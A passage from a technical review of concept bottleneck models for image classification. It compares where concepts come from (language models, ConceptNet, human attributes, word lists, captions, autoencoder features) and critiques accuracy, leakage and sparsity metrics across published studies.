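LM4CV did worse than the random layer on all four datasets. Its final layer is dense, so every class uses every concept. To give it an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues cut its concept set to five phrases, and the classifier had to distinguish all 200 bird classes or 1,000 ImageNet classes with those five. In the other methods, each class could use a different five from hundreds or thousands of concepts.

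Treating LM4CV this way is defensible. With 32 concepts and a dense layer, all 32 contribute to every prediction, so an explanation that lists only five is incomplete. But the test result depends on both the quality of the concepts and the design of the final layer. LM4CV's five phrases would also be the easiest vocabulary for a reader to learn in full, an advantage that NEC does not measure.

A better test of LM4CV's concepts would keep a larger set and train a sparse final layer on it. Srivastava and colleagues did this for LaBo, which has no built-in way to control NEC. However, the new layer drops LaBo's constraints on the weights, so the 24.27% accuracy on ImageNet reflects LaBo's concept scores with a different classifier.

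LM4CV's figures are also surprisingly low. Its accuracy on CUB averaged 15.25% over set sizes from 5 to 30, whereas Yan and colleagues reported 31.67% with eight concepts. Yan's team used a different version of CLIP, but its features are only slightly better for birds. A linear probe on them reached 71.7% in tests by Wang and Paschke, compared with the 67.4% that Zhao and colleagues reported for CLIP-RN50. Differences in training probably account for much of the gap between 15.25% and 31.67%.

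### When five concepts still leak

VLG-CBM's accuracy hardly depends on the limit on the number of effective concepts (NEC). With the bird-trained network, it reached 75.79% at an NEC of 5 and averaged 75.82% over all six NEC levels. This could mean that five well-detected concepts are enough to identify a bird, or that each concept score already encodes the species.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* supports the second explanation. The paper shows that VLG-CBM works with random concept names. It also tests a version whose detector searches every photo for every concept, not just those listed for the photo's species. Accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names, and the real names did slightly better when the classifier could use only a few concepts. With about five concepts per prediction, this version reached 69.12% on CUB, compared with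 76.67% for the original opaque network.

The correction is expensive. The paper estimates that running the detector this way on ImageNet would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

The paper's own method takes its concepts from inside the image network. On CUB, its real concepts gave higher accuracy than random names when predictions used three to five concepts, but similar accuracy from about ten concepts onwards. If that holds more widely, we can learn little about the concepts from comparisons that allow many of them per prediction. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), for example, compares all its methods at an NEC of about 30.

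### Other ways to count

A limit on NEC is also stricter for datasets with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. That may be too few if photos of a class vary widely. Pineapples, for example, may be peeled or growing in a field. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore counts concepts separately for each image. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of the product of its score and its weight for that class. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts that together supply a share τ of all contributions, averaged over images and classes.

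Suppose four concepts contribute 4.0, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 to a class, for a total of 5. With τ = 0.95, the largest contributions must add up to at least 4.75. The first two add up to 4.8, so NCC is two, although four weights are non-zero. With τ = 1, NCC is the same as NEC.

Limiting NCC instead of NEC to 5 made the most difference on a dataset of skin lesions with seven diagnoses. The paper's model could then use 47 concepts instead of 29, and its accuracy rose from 69.38% to 72.75%. On CUB, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose only from 72.54% to 73.70%.

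Zhao and colleagues object that controlling NEC requires changes to training. Their alternative, concept-efficient accuracy, can be calculated for any finished model:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β,

where m is the total number of concepts, k is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up, and β is 0.25. For CUB's 200 classes, k is 8. LaBo's 10,000 concepts give a divisor of about 1.45, which turns its accuracy of 66.8% into a CEA of 46.1%.

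The penalty for using more concepts is mild. If LaBo needed only 100 concepts for the same accuracy, its CEA would rise to just 54.8%. The measure also takes no account of what the concepts mean. Yan and colleagues' 512 random phrases, which reached 64.8% accuracy on CUB, would get a CEA of 49.2%. This is higher than LaBo's, though the two results used different versions of CLIP. With two classes, such as benign and malignant, k is 1, so the formula is undefined.

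### A non-linear concept layer

Instead of limiting the weights, Tapli and colleagues changed the concept layer so that it can't merge with the final layer into one linear classifier. They turn the image features f(x) into concept scores with two matrices, A and B, and a non-linear step between them:

scores = A · ReLU(B · f(x)).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer learns to reproduce the concept scores of SAIL, a vision-language model, and a final linear layer then learns to predict the classes.

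On ImageNet100, linear models stayed above 85% accuracy with random strings or Roman law terms as concepts. The non-linear model, however, lost about 25 points when random strings replaced GPT-3's concepts, and its results with the random strings also varied more over ten training runs.

Accuracy therefore depends more on the concepts in the non-linear model. But that model reached about 85.5% with GPT-3's concepts, so after losing 25 points it still scores about 60% with meaningless strings, on a task where guessing gives 1%. Some of the loss may also be due to set size, since there were 4,751 GPT-3 concepts and 2,500 random strings.

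ReLU doesn't rule out leakage in principle either. SAIL's scores for 2,500 strings are linear measurements of its image vector, and that many are probably enough to determine the whole vector. A concept layer that reproduced these scores perfectly would give the final layer all the information in that vector. Accuracy may drop with random strings because the layer learns their scores poorly, in which case a larger or better-trained layer could bring the leakage back.

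The non-linear step also lowers accuracy when the concepts are good. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, which trains the final layer to match a linear probe's outputs as well as the correct labels. The table shows the results on ImageNet100, where the probe itself reached 91.30%.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
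| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The non-linear step lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, and distillation recovers 3.3 of them. On Places365, distillation raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, still far below the probe's 47.33%.

Distillation trains the CBM to imitate an opaque classifier, so it could also train the CBM to use leaked information that helps it imitate. The non-linear models in the test with random strings were trained with distillation, so distillation doesn't remove their sensitivity to the concepts. But Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models need further tests for leakage.

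### Scoring the set before training

If a score could identify bad concept sets in advance, researchers could avoid training classifiers on them. Kim and colleagues use a visual activation score to rate one concept at a time. Tapli and colleagues rate the whole set, assuming that in a good set a few concepts stand out for each image, while irrelevant concepts all fit about equally badly.

For each image, they take a vision-language model's similarity to every concept, standardise the values and keep the 100 highest. The softmax function turns these into shares pⱼ, and the score is the entropy of the shares,

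H = −Σⱼ pⱼ · log pⱼ,

averaged over all images. Lower is better. With only four concepts, standardised values of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.53, while four equal values give the maximum of 1.39. With 100 concepts, the maximum is 4.61. A second version averages the similarities over each class before calculating the entropy.

The table shows the first version with two vision-language models. The relevant concepts for ImageNet100 and Places365 come from GPT-3. For CUB, they are the dataset's human-written attributes.

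| Vision-language model | Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| | Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| | Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |
| CLIP | Relevant | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| | Roman law | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| | Random strings | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

SAIL separates the sets clearly on ImageNet100. An entropy of 3.660 corresponds to shares spread evenly over about 39 concepts, and 4.504 to about 90. The sets ranked in the same order when the top 10 or 250 concepts were kept instead of the top 100.

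With CLIP, which most CBMs of this type use, GPT-3's concepts and Roman law differ by only 0.001 on ImageNet100, and Roman law scores better on CUB and Places365. Averaging by class hardly helps on ImageNet100, where the figures become 4.517 and 4.529. With another model, FLAIR, Roman law scores better on ImageNet100 and Places365. The first version ranks Roman law above the relevant concepts in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, although Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models and datasets. The relevant concepts beat random strings in all twelve.

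Choosing between two plausible concept sets is harder than rejecting one about Roman law, and Tapli and colleagues didn't test whether lower entropy predicts higher accuracy when both sets are plausible. Low entropy could even be a bad sign, because concepts that contain class names would probably stand out strongly on photos of those classes, which would lower the entropy but make the explanations circular.

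Tapli and colleagues also tried using the score to clean up a concept set. They mixed CUB's attributes with random words, which made up 25% of the set, and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random, averaged over ten trials.

These figures don't fit the set-up. If a quarter of the set is random words, about 25% of randomly removed concepts should be random words. Taken literally, the figures mean that the entropy score did worse than chance at finding random words. The percentages may instead be the share of all random words that each method removed. Random removal would then have deleted about 13.7% of the whole set, and about a third of the concepts that the entropy score removed would have been random words. That would be better than chance,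 but the other two thirds would have been bird attributes.

### What a sound comparison needs

A test of whether GPT-5 writes better concepts for CUB than GPT-3 needs to use the same image network and the same vision-language model for both sets, because these can easily affect accuracy more than the concepts do. In Tapli and colleagues' tests on ImageNet100, replacing the ResNet-50 with a newer image network, Perception Encoder, raised accuracy from 90.12% to 96.14% when the concept scores came from the vision-language model SigLIP. With the ResNet-50, accuracy ranged from 85.56% to 90.12% depending on the vision-language model. Their method reached 92.50% on CIFAR-100, compared with LF-CBM's published 65.13%, but the two results use different image networks, so the gap is weak evidence that the method itself is better.

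The two sets should also contain the same number of candidate concepts, because a sparse final layer selects the most useful ones and has more to choose from in a larger set. Any annotator that labels the training photos shouldn't receive the species name or a list of concepts chosen for that species. Language models write a different list each time, so the comparison needs several lists from each model as well as several training runs.

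Each set then needs a control with the same number of random phrases, processed in the same way. Wang and Paschke express the benefit of real concepts as a percentage of the accuracy with random ones:

improvement = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts.

With two concepts per class on CUB, LaBo reached 65.13% accuracy and random phrases reached 52.23%, a relative improvement of 24.7%. With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 90.93% and 89.20%, a relative improvement of 1.9%. A test on CIFAR-10 with 60 concepts would therefore probably not distinguish GPT-5's concepts from GPT-3's.

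The percentage improvement over random phrases can also rise without better concepts. Wang and Paschke's tree-shaped model was about as accurate as LaBo on CIFAR-10, at 91.59%, but its improvement was 19.8% because random phrases reached only 76.46% in the tree. Researchers should report both accuracies alongside the percentage.

Concept sets should be compared at more than one limit on the number of concepts, because their ranking may change with the limit. *AnyBottle* reports how many concepts a model needs to reach 90%, 95% and 98% of its full accuracy. On three of its datasets, 27 or fewer were enough for 90%. Results are also hard to compare across papers, even at the same limit. Uyterlinde and colleagues report 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet with ten concepts, more than double their baseline, while Srivastava and colleagues report 52.88% for LF-CBM with five, using a different image network.

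A set that passes all these tests may still owe its advantage to concept scores that don't measure the concepts they are named after. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that two models can have the same evaluation scores and still differ considerably in leakage. The comparison therefore needs a direct measure of leakage, such as the score of Debole and colleagues, which requires reliable human concept labels for at least some photos.

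## Language-model concepts compared with concepts from people, dictionaries and images

Besides language models, researchers have taken concepts from a knowledge graph, a tool for identifying birds, lists of common English words, captions, and the features inside trained networks. These sources are hard to rank because a paper that introduces a new one usually changes the concept scores or the final layer too. A few experiments change only the concept set, and in most of them accuracy changes by less than three points.

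### A knowledge graph

Oikarinen and colleagues compared GPT-3 with ConceptNet, the graph of everyday knowledge that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used. They built LF-CBM from each source, with the same filters and training. ConceptNet works best with common single words, so they split longer class names into separate words. For "great white shark", they used the concepts that the graph links to "great", "white" and "shark".

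| Dataset | GPT-3 concepts | ConceptNet concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 86.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 63.62% |
| Places365 | 43.68% | 42.49% |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 71.52% |
| CUB | 74.31% | 2.19% |

On the first four datasets, GPT-3's concepts are better by 0.1 to 1.5 points, a small advantage over a list that contains everything related to the word "great". The sparse final layer can presumably leave out most of the irrelevant concepts when enough others are available.

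On CUB, the ConceptNet version reaches only 2.19% accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the graph has no concepts for names as specific as "groove-billed ani". But poor concepts alone shouldn't lower accuracy that far, because in Srivastava and colleagues' tests, a random concept layer on a ResNet-18 trained on CUB reached 68.9% with only five concepts per class. More likely, hardly any concepts were left after filtering. If so, the result shows that ConceptNet covers few bird species, and doesn't measure the quality of its concepts for the species it does cover.

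Most of LF-CBM's lead over the earlier method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues comes from parts of LF-CBM other than its GPT-3 concepts. The earlier method reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with concepts from ConceptNet (56.0% in the figures that Oikarinen and colleagues cite). In the experiment, LF-CBM reached 63.6% with ConceptNet concepts and 65.1% with GPT-3 concepts.

### Attributes chosen by people

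Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3's concepts with CUB's 312 attributes, a list that people wrote for birdwatchers. They trained linear classifiers on three kinds of scores: annotators' labels for the CUB attributes, weighted by the annotators' confidence; CLIP's scores for the same attributes; and CLIP's scores for GPT-3 concepts that LM4CV had selected.

| Scores | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | 312 concepts |
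|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels for the attributes | 3.75% | 7.15% | 9.78% | 43.37% |
| CLIP's scores for the attributes | 12.64% | 26.41% | 28.69% | 52.60% |
| CLIP's scores for GPT-3 concepts | 31.67% | 48.55% | 60.27% | 65.17% |

The first two rows use the same words, so only the scores differ. The classifier is more accurate with CLIP's scores than with people's labels, even when those are yes-or-no labels, which gave 47.38% accuracy with all 312 attributes. Yan and colleagues conclude that the human annotations are noisier. Leakage is another possible reason, since Debole and colleagues found that CLIP agrees only weakly with human labels on CUB.

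In the last two rows, GPT-3's concepts score 12.6 points higher in the largest set, but the rows differ in how the concepts were selected as well as in their words. LM4CV used the class labels to search its pool for concepts that separate the species, while the 312 attributes are the whole list. For the smaller sets, Yan and colleagues chose the attributes with the highest total confidence across all photos. This favours traits that annotators often marked with certainty, many of which fit dozens of species. A fairer test would run LM4CV's search on both lists.

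The attributes are also repetitive, with a separate one for each colour in a group such as wing colour. This suits a field guide better than CLIP. Yan and colleagues' experiments showed that large sets of such similar phrases do worse than random words. With 256 random phrases, accuracy on CUB was only slightly below 64.8%, so 312 random phrases would probably have beaten the attributes too. GPT-3's 12.6-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it chooses better bird features than people do.

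Other comparisons with the human attributes are even less controlled. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that LF-CBM reaches 74.3% on CUB, while the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues reaches only 59.6% with attributes from experts, but the two methods also score their concepts differently. The human list has one advantage over GPT-3's, which is that its labels let researchers check the concept scores.

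### Lists of common words

A general vocabulary is compiled without knowledge of the classes. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) compared the 20,000 most common English words with concepts from a language model. They tested each list in the same kind of CBM for ImageNet, built on four existing image classifiers.

| Image classifier | Common words | Language-model concepts |
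|---|---|---|
| Swin V2 Base | 82.60% | 80.34% |
| ConvNeXt Base | 82.80% | 80.24% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 86.40% | 84.03% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.30% | 76.37% |

The common words are better by 2.3 to 2.9 points. The reason probably lies in how this CBM calculates its predictions. Sammani and colleagues first train a small network that maps the classifier's image features into the vector space of a text encoder, so that the image vector f can be compared with any text. The concept scores are the similarities between f and the concept vectors, which form the rows of a matrix C. The weights of the final layer are the similarities between the concept vectors and the class names, whose vectors form the rows of U. The final layer needs no training, and the class scores are

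f Cᵀ · C Uᵀ = f (CᵀC) Uᵀ.

If CᵀC is the identity matrix, the class scores are the same as if the model compared the image directly with the class names. Suppose the image vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the class-name vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without concepts, the class scores are 0.6 and 0.8. With two perpendicular concept vectors, such as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), CᵀC is the identity and the scores stay the same. With two similar vectors, such as (0.8, 0.6) for "red wings" and (0.6, 0.8) for "yellow wings", the scores become 1.368 and 1.376. The second class still wins, but its lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.008.

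Accuracy in this model therefore depends on how evenly the concept vectors spread over the space, regardless of what the concepts mean. Twenty thousand words on subjects from law to cooking are likely to spread more evenly than a shorter list about the appearance of animals and tools. The final layer can't compensate for an uneven list because it has no trained weights. The longer list's advantage is real for this type of CBM, but it may not carry over to models that learn their final layer.

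The explanations can get worse as the accuracy improves. For the drake, a male duck, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name with the musician. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "Tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues report that these associations were much less severe with LF-CBM's concept set for ImageNet. They consider the associations negligible because they contribute only about 0.01% of the total score, but the average contribution among 20,000 words is 0.005%, so a small share doesn't distinguish harmless concepts from those that determine the prediction.

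### Letting photos choose the words

He and colleagues also start from common words but use photos to find the ones that suit each class. Their method, V2C-CBM, works as follows:

1. It takes common nouns and adjectives and combines them into phrases such as "red apple" and "made of white fur". It removes phrases that contain a class name.
2. For each class, it searches 200,000 unlabelled ImageNet photos for those that CLIP finds most similar to the class name.
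3. It finds the five phrases that best match each of these photos and keeps the 500 most frequent phrases per class.
4. It matches the remaining phrases to labelled training photos and keeps the most frequent ones, which become the concepts of that class.

The cleanest test of the vocabulary is an experiment by He and colleagues on Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes. They removed every word that can describe food from the starting list, then tried using only the removed words, keeping the rest of the method the same.

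| Starting vocabulary | 1 image per class | 4 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 58.6% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
| Common words that can't describe food | 29.7% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Food words only | 50.2% | 81.2% | 92.4% |

Removing the food words lowers accuracy by 28.9 points with one training image per class, but by only 6.5 points with all the images. With all the images, the classifier still identifies 86.3% of the dishes correctly without any food words. Relevance therefore matters most when training images are scarce, as it did for GPT-3's descriptions in LaBo. The full list does slightly better than food words alone, so a broad vocabulary does no harm if the training images can be used to filter it.

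Using photos to select concepts can also produce unsuitable ones. For the ice bear, V2C-CBM's three most frequent concepts are "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". All three are short and visible, as He and colleagues intended, but the enclosure presumably belongs to a zoo, and "white bear" is nearly the name of the class.

V2C-CBM also needs some knowledge of the classes, because CLIP uses the class names to find suitable photos. When He and colleagues searched with the labelled training photos instead, accuracy on flowers fell from 88.4% to 77.2% with one image per class. With 16 images per class, the difference was half a percentage point.

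The V2C-CBM paper reports that its method was 0.4 points more accurate than LaBo when both used all training images. When Zhao and colleagues reran both methods with the same version of CLIP, LaBo was 0.3 points ahead (85.6% against 85.3%, averaged over 11 datasets). With enough data, the two sources of concepts seem equally good.

### Showing photos to the language model

Photos can also help the language model write the concepts. In PS-CBM, Zhao and colleagues give GPT-4o the class name and a few training photos. They choose the first photo at random, then repeatedly add the one that differs most from those already chosen, so that the examples are varied. GPT-4o could then describe both the adult and the young of a bird species, for example, where the name alone might lead it to describe only the adult.

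LaBo gives each class its own concepts, which leads to many near-duplicates, while LF-CBM puts all concepts in one pool that every class can use. PS-CBM ("PS" stands for "partially shared") merges concepts that score similarly on the same photos and assigns each merged concept to all the classes it came from. On CIFAR-10, for example, airplanes and birds share "two wings", and cars and trucks share "side mirrors".

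To decide which concepts to merge, PS-CBM compares their lists of CLIP scores over the training photos, using a cosine similarity threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999. This is less strict than it sounds, because CLIP's scores fall in such a narrow range that almost any two lists have a high cosine similarity. For example, if one concept scores 0.24, 0.20 and 0.22 on three photos and another scores 0.20, 0.24 and 0.22, their cosine similarity is 0.989, even though the photo that fits each concept best fits the other worst.

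With the CLIP model ViT-L/14, PS-CBM averaged 87.4% over the 11 datasets, using about 500 concepts per dataset. VLG-CBM averaged 86.4% with about 740, and LaBo 85.6% with more than 8,000. These are differences between whole methods, and Zhao and colleagues don't report results for PS-CBM without photos given to GPT-4o. They do report that, by CLIP's scores, PS-CBM's concepts match the photos better than LaBo's or V2C-CBM's on datasets of textures, satellite images and human actions. However, PS-CBM has an advantage on this measure because it has already removed the concepts that CLIP matches poorly.

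The concept labels could also explain part of the accuracy. PS-CBM labels a concept as present in a training photo only if CLIP's score is high enough and the concept belongs to the photo's class. As in VLG-CBM, the labels therefore contain information about the class, which the concept layer can learn. This may be why PS-CBM's average accuracy is slightly higher than the linear probe's (86.8%), even though both use the same image features.

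### Adding what the words miss

A concept list written by a language model may lack the differences between classes that matter most, and filtering can't add them. *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Liu, Zhang and Gu, presents HybridCBM, which fills these gaps by adding learned vectors to a set of concepts from GPT-3.5. The added vectors have the same length as CLIP's text vectors, and training adjusts them to help the classifier. A small language model then translates each one into a phrase.

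Liu and colleagues varied the share of learned vectors while keeping the total number of concepts the same. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets with ten concepts per class. The two columns show results for two ways of choosing the GPT-3.5 concepts.

| Share of learned vectors | LaBo's selection rule | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.27% | 82.88% |
| 20% | 85.47% | 85.28% |
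| 40% | 86.28% | 86.30% |
| 60% | 86.51% | 86.62% |
| 80% | 86.87% | 86.82% |
| 100% | 87.13% | 87.13% |

Accuracy rises with every step away from written concepts. With no GPT-3.5 concepts left, the model matches the linear probe, which reached 87.09%. Replacing two concepts in ten with learned vectors also removes most of the benefit of LaBo's selection rule. Accuracy here is about three points lower with written concepts than with free vectors, but the gap narrows as the set grows and is 2.3 points with 20 concepts per class.

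When Liu and colleagues trained the concept vectors only to improve classification, the vectors translated into useless phrases. GPT-4o classified fewer than one in a thousand of these phrases as having any relationship with a photo of the class. Liu and colleagues then added penalties that pull the vectors towards photos of their own class, push them apart from one another and keep them in the region where written concepts lie. The share of phrases classified as related rose to 46.2%, close to the 48.5% for the written concepts that LaBo's rule had selected. Accuracy hardly changed, from 84.60% without the penalties to 84.54% with them.

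Two versions of HybridCBM had the same accuracy, although the concepts in one translated into sensible phrases about half the time and those in the other didn't translate into anything. Even the sensible phrases are only labels for the learned vectors, which HybridCBM, unlike LM4CV, doesn't replace with real phrases. A phrase may therefore differ from its vector in ways that affect the prediction. Some phrases are also false or describe things that can't be seen in a photo. The top concepts for the Laysan albatross include "lays 4-6 white eggs", although albatrosses lay a single egg.

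### Captions as a source

A method can collect the words a vision-language model uses to describe the training photos, rather than starting from class names. Liu and colleagues tried a simple version of this by replacing the learned vectors in HybridCBM with captions of sampled photos. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.4% to 60.7%. Their small translation model wrote the captions, so better captions might have given higher accuracy.

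The method in *Caption Bottleneck Models* relies on a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, which writes several captions for each photo. A fixed rule replaces class names and group names with a general term such as "the object". A text classifier then learns to predict the class from the captions alone. To find out which phrases matter, the method deletes one phrase at a time and measures how far the score of the correct class falls:

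importance = max(0, score with the phrase − score without it).

If a caption scores 4.0 for the horned lark with the phrase "small black tufts on the head" and 2.5 without it, the phrase has an importance of 1.5. The method adds up these values over many captions, groups phrases with similar meanings and keeps the highest-ranking groups as the concepts for the class.

The paper tests the resulting list separately from the text classifier by putting it into VLG-CBM in place of the language-model concepts and changing nothing else.

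| Dataset | Original concepts | Concepts from captions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.55% | 88.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.73% | 66.13% |
| CUB | 75.79% | 76.25% |

The models behind these figures could use five concepts per class on average. Captions give higher accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Few comparisons in this field are as well controlled, but VLG-CBM is poorly suited to measuring concept quality because it can classify birds even with concepts like "bird pizza". A much better list might therefore raise accuracy only slightly.

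The lists differ a little more clearly when a language model judges them. GPT-3.5 classified 92% of the caption concepts for CUB as belonging to their class, compared with 86% of VLG-CBM's original concepts and 46% of HybridCBM's. GPT-3.5 was given only text, so it could check whether a phrase suits the species but not whether a photo shows the feature described.

Used on its own as a classifier, the caption method reaches 76.9% on CUB and 93.7% on Food-101, but only 84.2% on Flower-102, where CBMs that use CLIP's image features typically exceed 94%. Captions apparently leave out details that distinguish flowers. The paper describes the design as free of leakage because the classifier receives only text. Text-only input rules out hidden numerical signals, but a vision-language model that recognises a species may describe what it has learned about the species instead of what the photo shows,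 even if the name is removed from the caption.

### Naming what a network has already learned

A trained classifier must already respond to features that separate its classes. Two methods from 2026 extract these features first and look for names afterwards. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector of image features as a combination of a few building blocks. If a is the feature vector, h the list of amounts of each block and â the vector rebuilt from them, training minimises

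‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|,

averaged over the images. The first term keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original. The second pushes most of the amounts to zero, so that each image uses only a few blocks. Ideally, each block then corresponds to one recognisable property.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* applies this to a classifier trained on the task. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a given block and ten that don't activate it, and writes a short name for the difference. Half of the second group resemble images in the first, which should make GPT-4.1 name something more specific than "a bird".

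The name is only a guess about what the block detects, so the method trains a new concept layer instead of using the block's own values as concept scores. GPT-4.1 provides the training labels by marking whether each image shows the named property, for up to 1,000 images per concept, 25 at a time. Even if the name describes the block wrongly, the labels are based on the name, so the new layer's scores should match it better than the block's values would.

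With about five concepts per prediction on CUB, this method was 4.6 points more accurate than the version of VLG-CBM that searches every photo for every concept. Neither model receives concept labels that depend on the species, which makes this a better comparison than most, but the two use different annotators (GPT-4.1 and Grounding DINO) as well as different concepts. By design, this method's concept list can contain only what the original network learned, including any reliance on backgrounds.

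Gong and colleagues take their building blocks from CLIP's image features instead. A multimodal language model describes the photos that activate each block most strongly, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. It then scores the candidates and discards any that describe the background, aren't visible or don't help tell the classes apart. To classify a photo, the method writes the photo's image vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and drops the remainder. The weights are the concept scores.

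Without any training images, the rebuilt vectors were within about 0.3 points of the original CLIP vectors' accuracy on each of 11 datasets. However, this accuracy is a weak test of the concepts, as it is with large concept sets, because texts can rebuild the image vectors whatever the words mean.

### Revising the list from errors

In all these methods, the list is complete before anyone knows which photos the classifier will get wrong. A person would instead notice that the model confuses two species and then look for a feature that separates them.

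*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, a method that searches for a small concept set of fixed size. At each step, it drops one concept and asks a language model to propose a replacement based on part of the training data. It accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how well the new set explains data that the language model didn't use for the proposal. A concept that sounds plausible but doesn't help is therefore likely to be rejected. The accepted sets also show how certain the choice of concepts is. If "black cap" appears in nearly all of them, the data support it strongly, while a concept that is often swapped with others is interchangeable with them.

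The language model also has to judge whether each concept applies to each example, so every new proposal requires another round of annotation. This is practical for a handful of concepts but much less so for the thousands in LaBo. Feng and colleagues report that BC-LLM found relevant concepts faster than other interpretable methods and performed better on data unlike the training set.

In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the language model more control by using it as an agent that adds and removes concepts in response to feedback from the classifier, so the size of the list doesn't have to be set in advance. The language model can also correct concept scores that conflict with its own knowledge. They report a 6% gain in accuracy across six datasets, but their method also changes how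 the model scores concepts, so the gain can't be credited to the revisions to the list alone. Letting a language model overrule scores is also risky, since it may replace what the photo shows with what is usually true of the class.

Both approaches make the concepts depend on the classifier's results, so they share a weakness with LM4CV's search. If a phrase improves accuracy because CLIP or another annotator responds to something in the photo that the phrase doesn't describe, the search will keep it. Feedback from labels can help identify useless concepts but can't detect misnamed ones.

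### Medical images

Class names are weak prompts in medicine because a diagnosis usually names a disease process rather than an appearance. "Basal cell carcinoma", for example, refers to a type of cell that isn't visible in a photo of the skin. GPT-3 responded to such names with phrases about risk, frequency and treatment, which Kim and colleagues filtered out for HAM10000. CLIP also may not recognise a dermatologist's terms, even when the language model supplies the right ones. Oikarinen and colleagues expect LF-CBM to do worse on medical data for these reasons, and they recommend methods that use human concept labels where such labels exist.

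Zhao and colleagues' results for HAM10000 include several sources of concepts.

| Method | Source of concepts | Accuracy with CLIP-RN50 | Accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM4CV | language model | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| LF-CBM | language model | 70.2% | 72.3% |
| V2C-CBM | common words, filtered by photos | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| LaBo | language model | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| VLG-CBM | language model | 79.8% | 82.0% |
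| PS-CBM | language model with example photos | 83.4% | 82.8% |
| Linear probe | none | 79.8% | 81.5% |

LM4CV's accuracy is the same with both versions of CLIP and almost equal to the share of ordinary moles in the dataset, about 67%, so it probably answers "mole" for nearly every photo. The other figures are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier should be judged by how far it exceeds the accuracy it would get by always answering "mole".

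PS-CBM, which gives its language model example photos, does best with both image networks. The photos may help a language model that has learned more about the disease than about its appearance. But PS-CBM's lead over VLG-CBM, which gives its language model no photos, falls from 3.6 points to 0.8 with the larger version of CLIP. Both methods use the diagnosis when they label concepts on the training photos. The methods that don't do this score from 66.8% to 80.5%, and three of them use concepts from language models. How a method labels its concepts seems to matter at least as much as where they come from.

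*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024), by several members of the LaBo team, introduces KnoBo, a method in which a language model writes concepts based on passages retrieved from medical textbooks or from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The concepts can then name the signs that clinicians look for, even if a prompt with the diagnosis alone would not produce them. KnoBo also trains a separate detector for each concept, so it does not rely on CLIP's similarity scores for unfamiliar terms. The detectors are trained on medical images with accompanying text, from which a language model can infer whether the sign is present.

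The team mainly studied how models perform on patients unlike those in their training data. If most of the sick patients in a set of chest x-rays are men, a network trained on it might learn to recognise men, and its accuracy falls sharply if the pattern reverses in the test data. On chest x-rays and skin lesions with such misleading patterns, KnoBo outperformed ordinary fine-tuned networks by 32.4% on average. Its concept set of clinical signs doesn't include the patient's sex, so the classifier has less opportunity to rely on it. Koh and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of the same kind when they shuffled the backgrounds in bird images.

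The comparison with fine-tuned networks measures the whole method, including the trained detectors, so it doesn't show how much better textbook concepts are than concepts from a class-name prompt. The team's comparison of document collections comes closer to isolating the effect of the source. PubMed gave more varied concepts and better predictions than the other collections, including textbooks. With any written source, a doctor who doubts a concept can also look up the passage it came from, a practical advantage that none of the accuracy figures measure.

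## What a person can learn from the explanations

A CBM usually explains a prediction by listing the five concepts with the largest contributions (score times weight). The contributions of all the concepts, plus a fixed constant, add up to the class total, so the full list is an exact account of the last step. But people rarely see the full list, and the top five may account for most of the total or almost none of it.

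### Whether five concepts account for the decision

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB. They kept the five largest weights for each species, set the others to zero and counted how many predictions changed.

| Method | Trained with five concepts per class | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | yes | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | no | 49.21% |
| LaBo | no | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | no | 98.34% |

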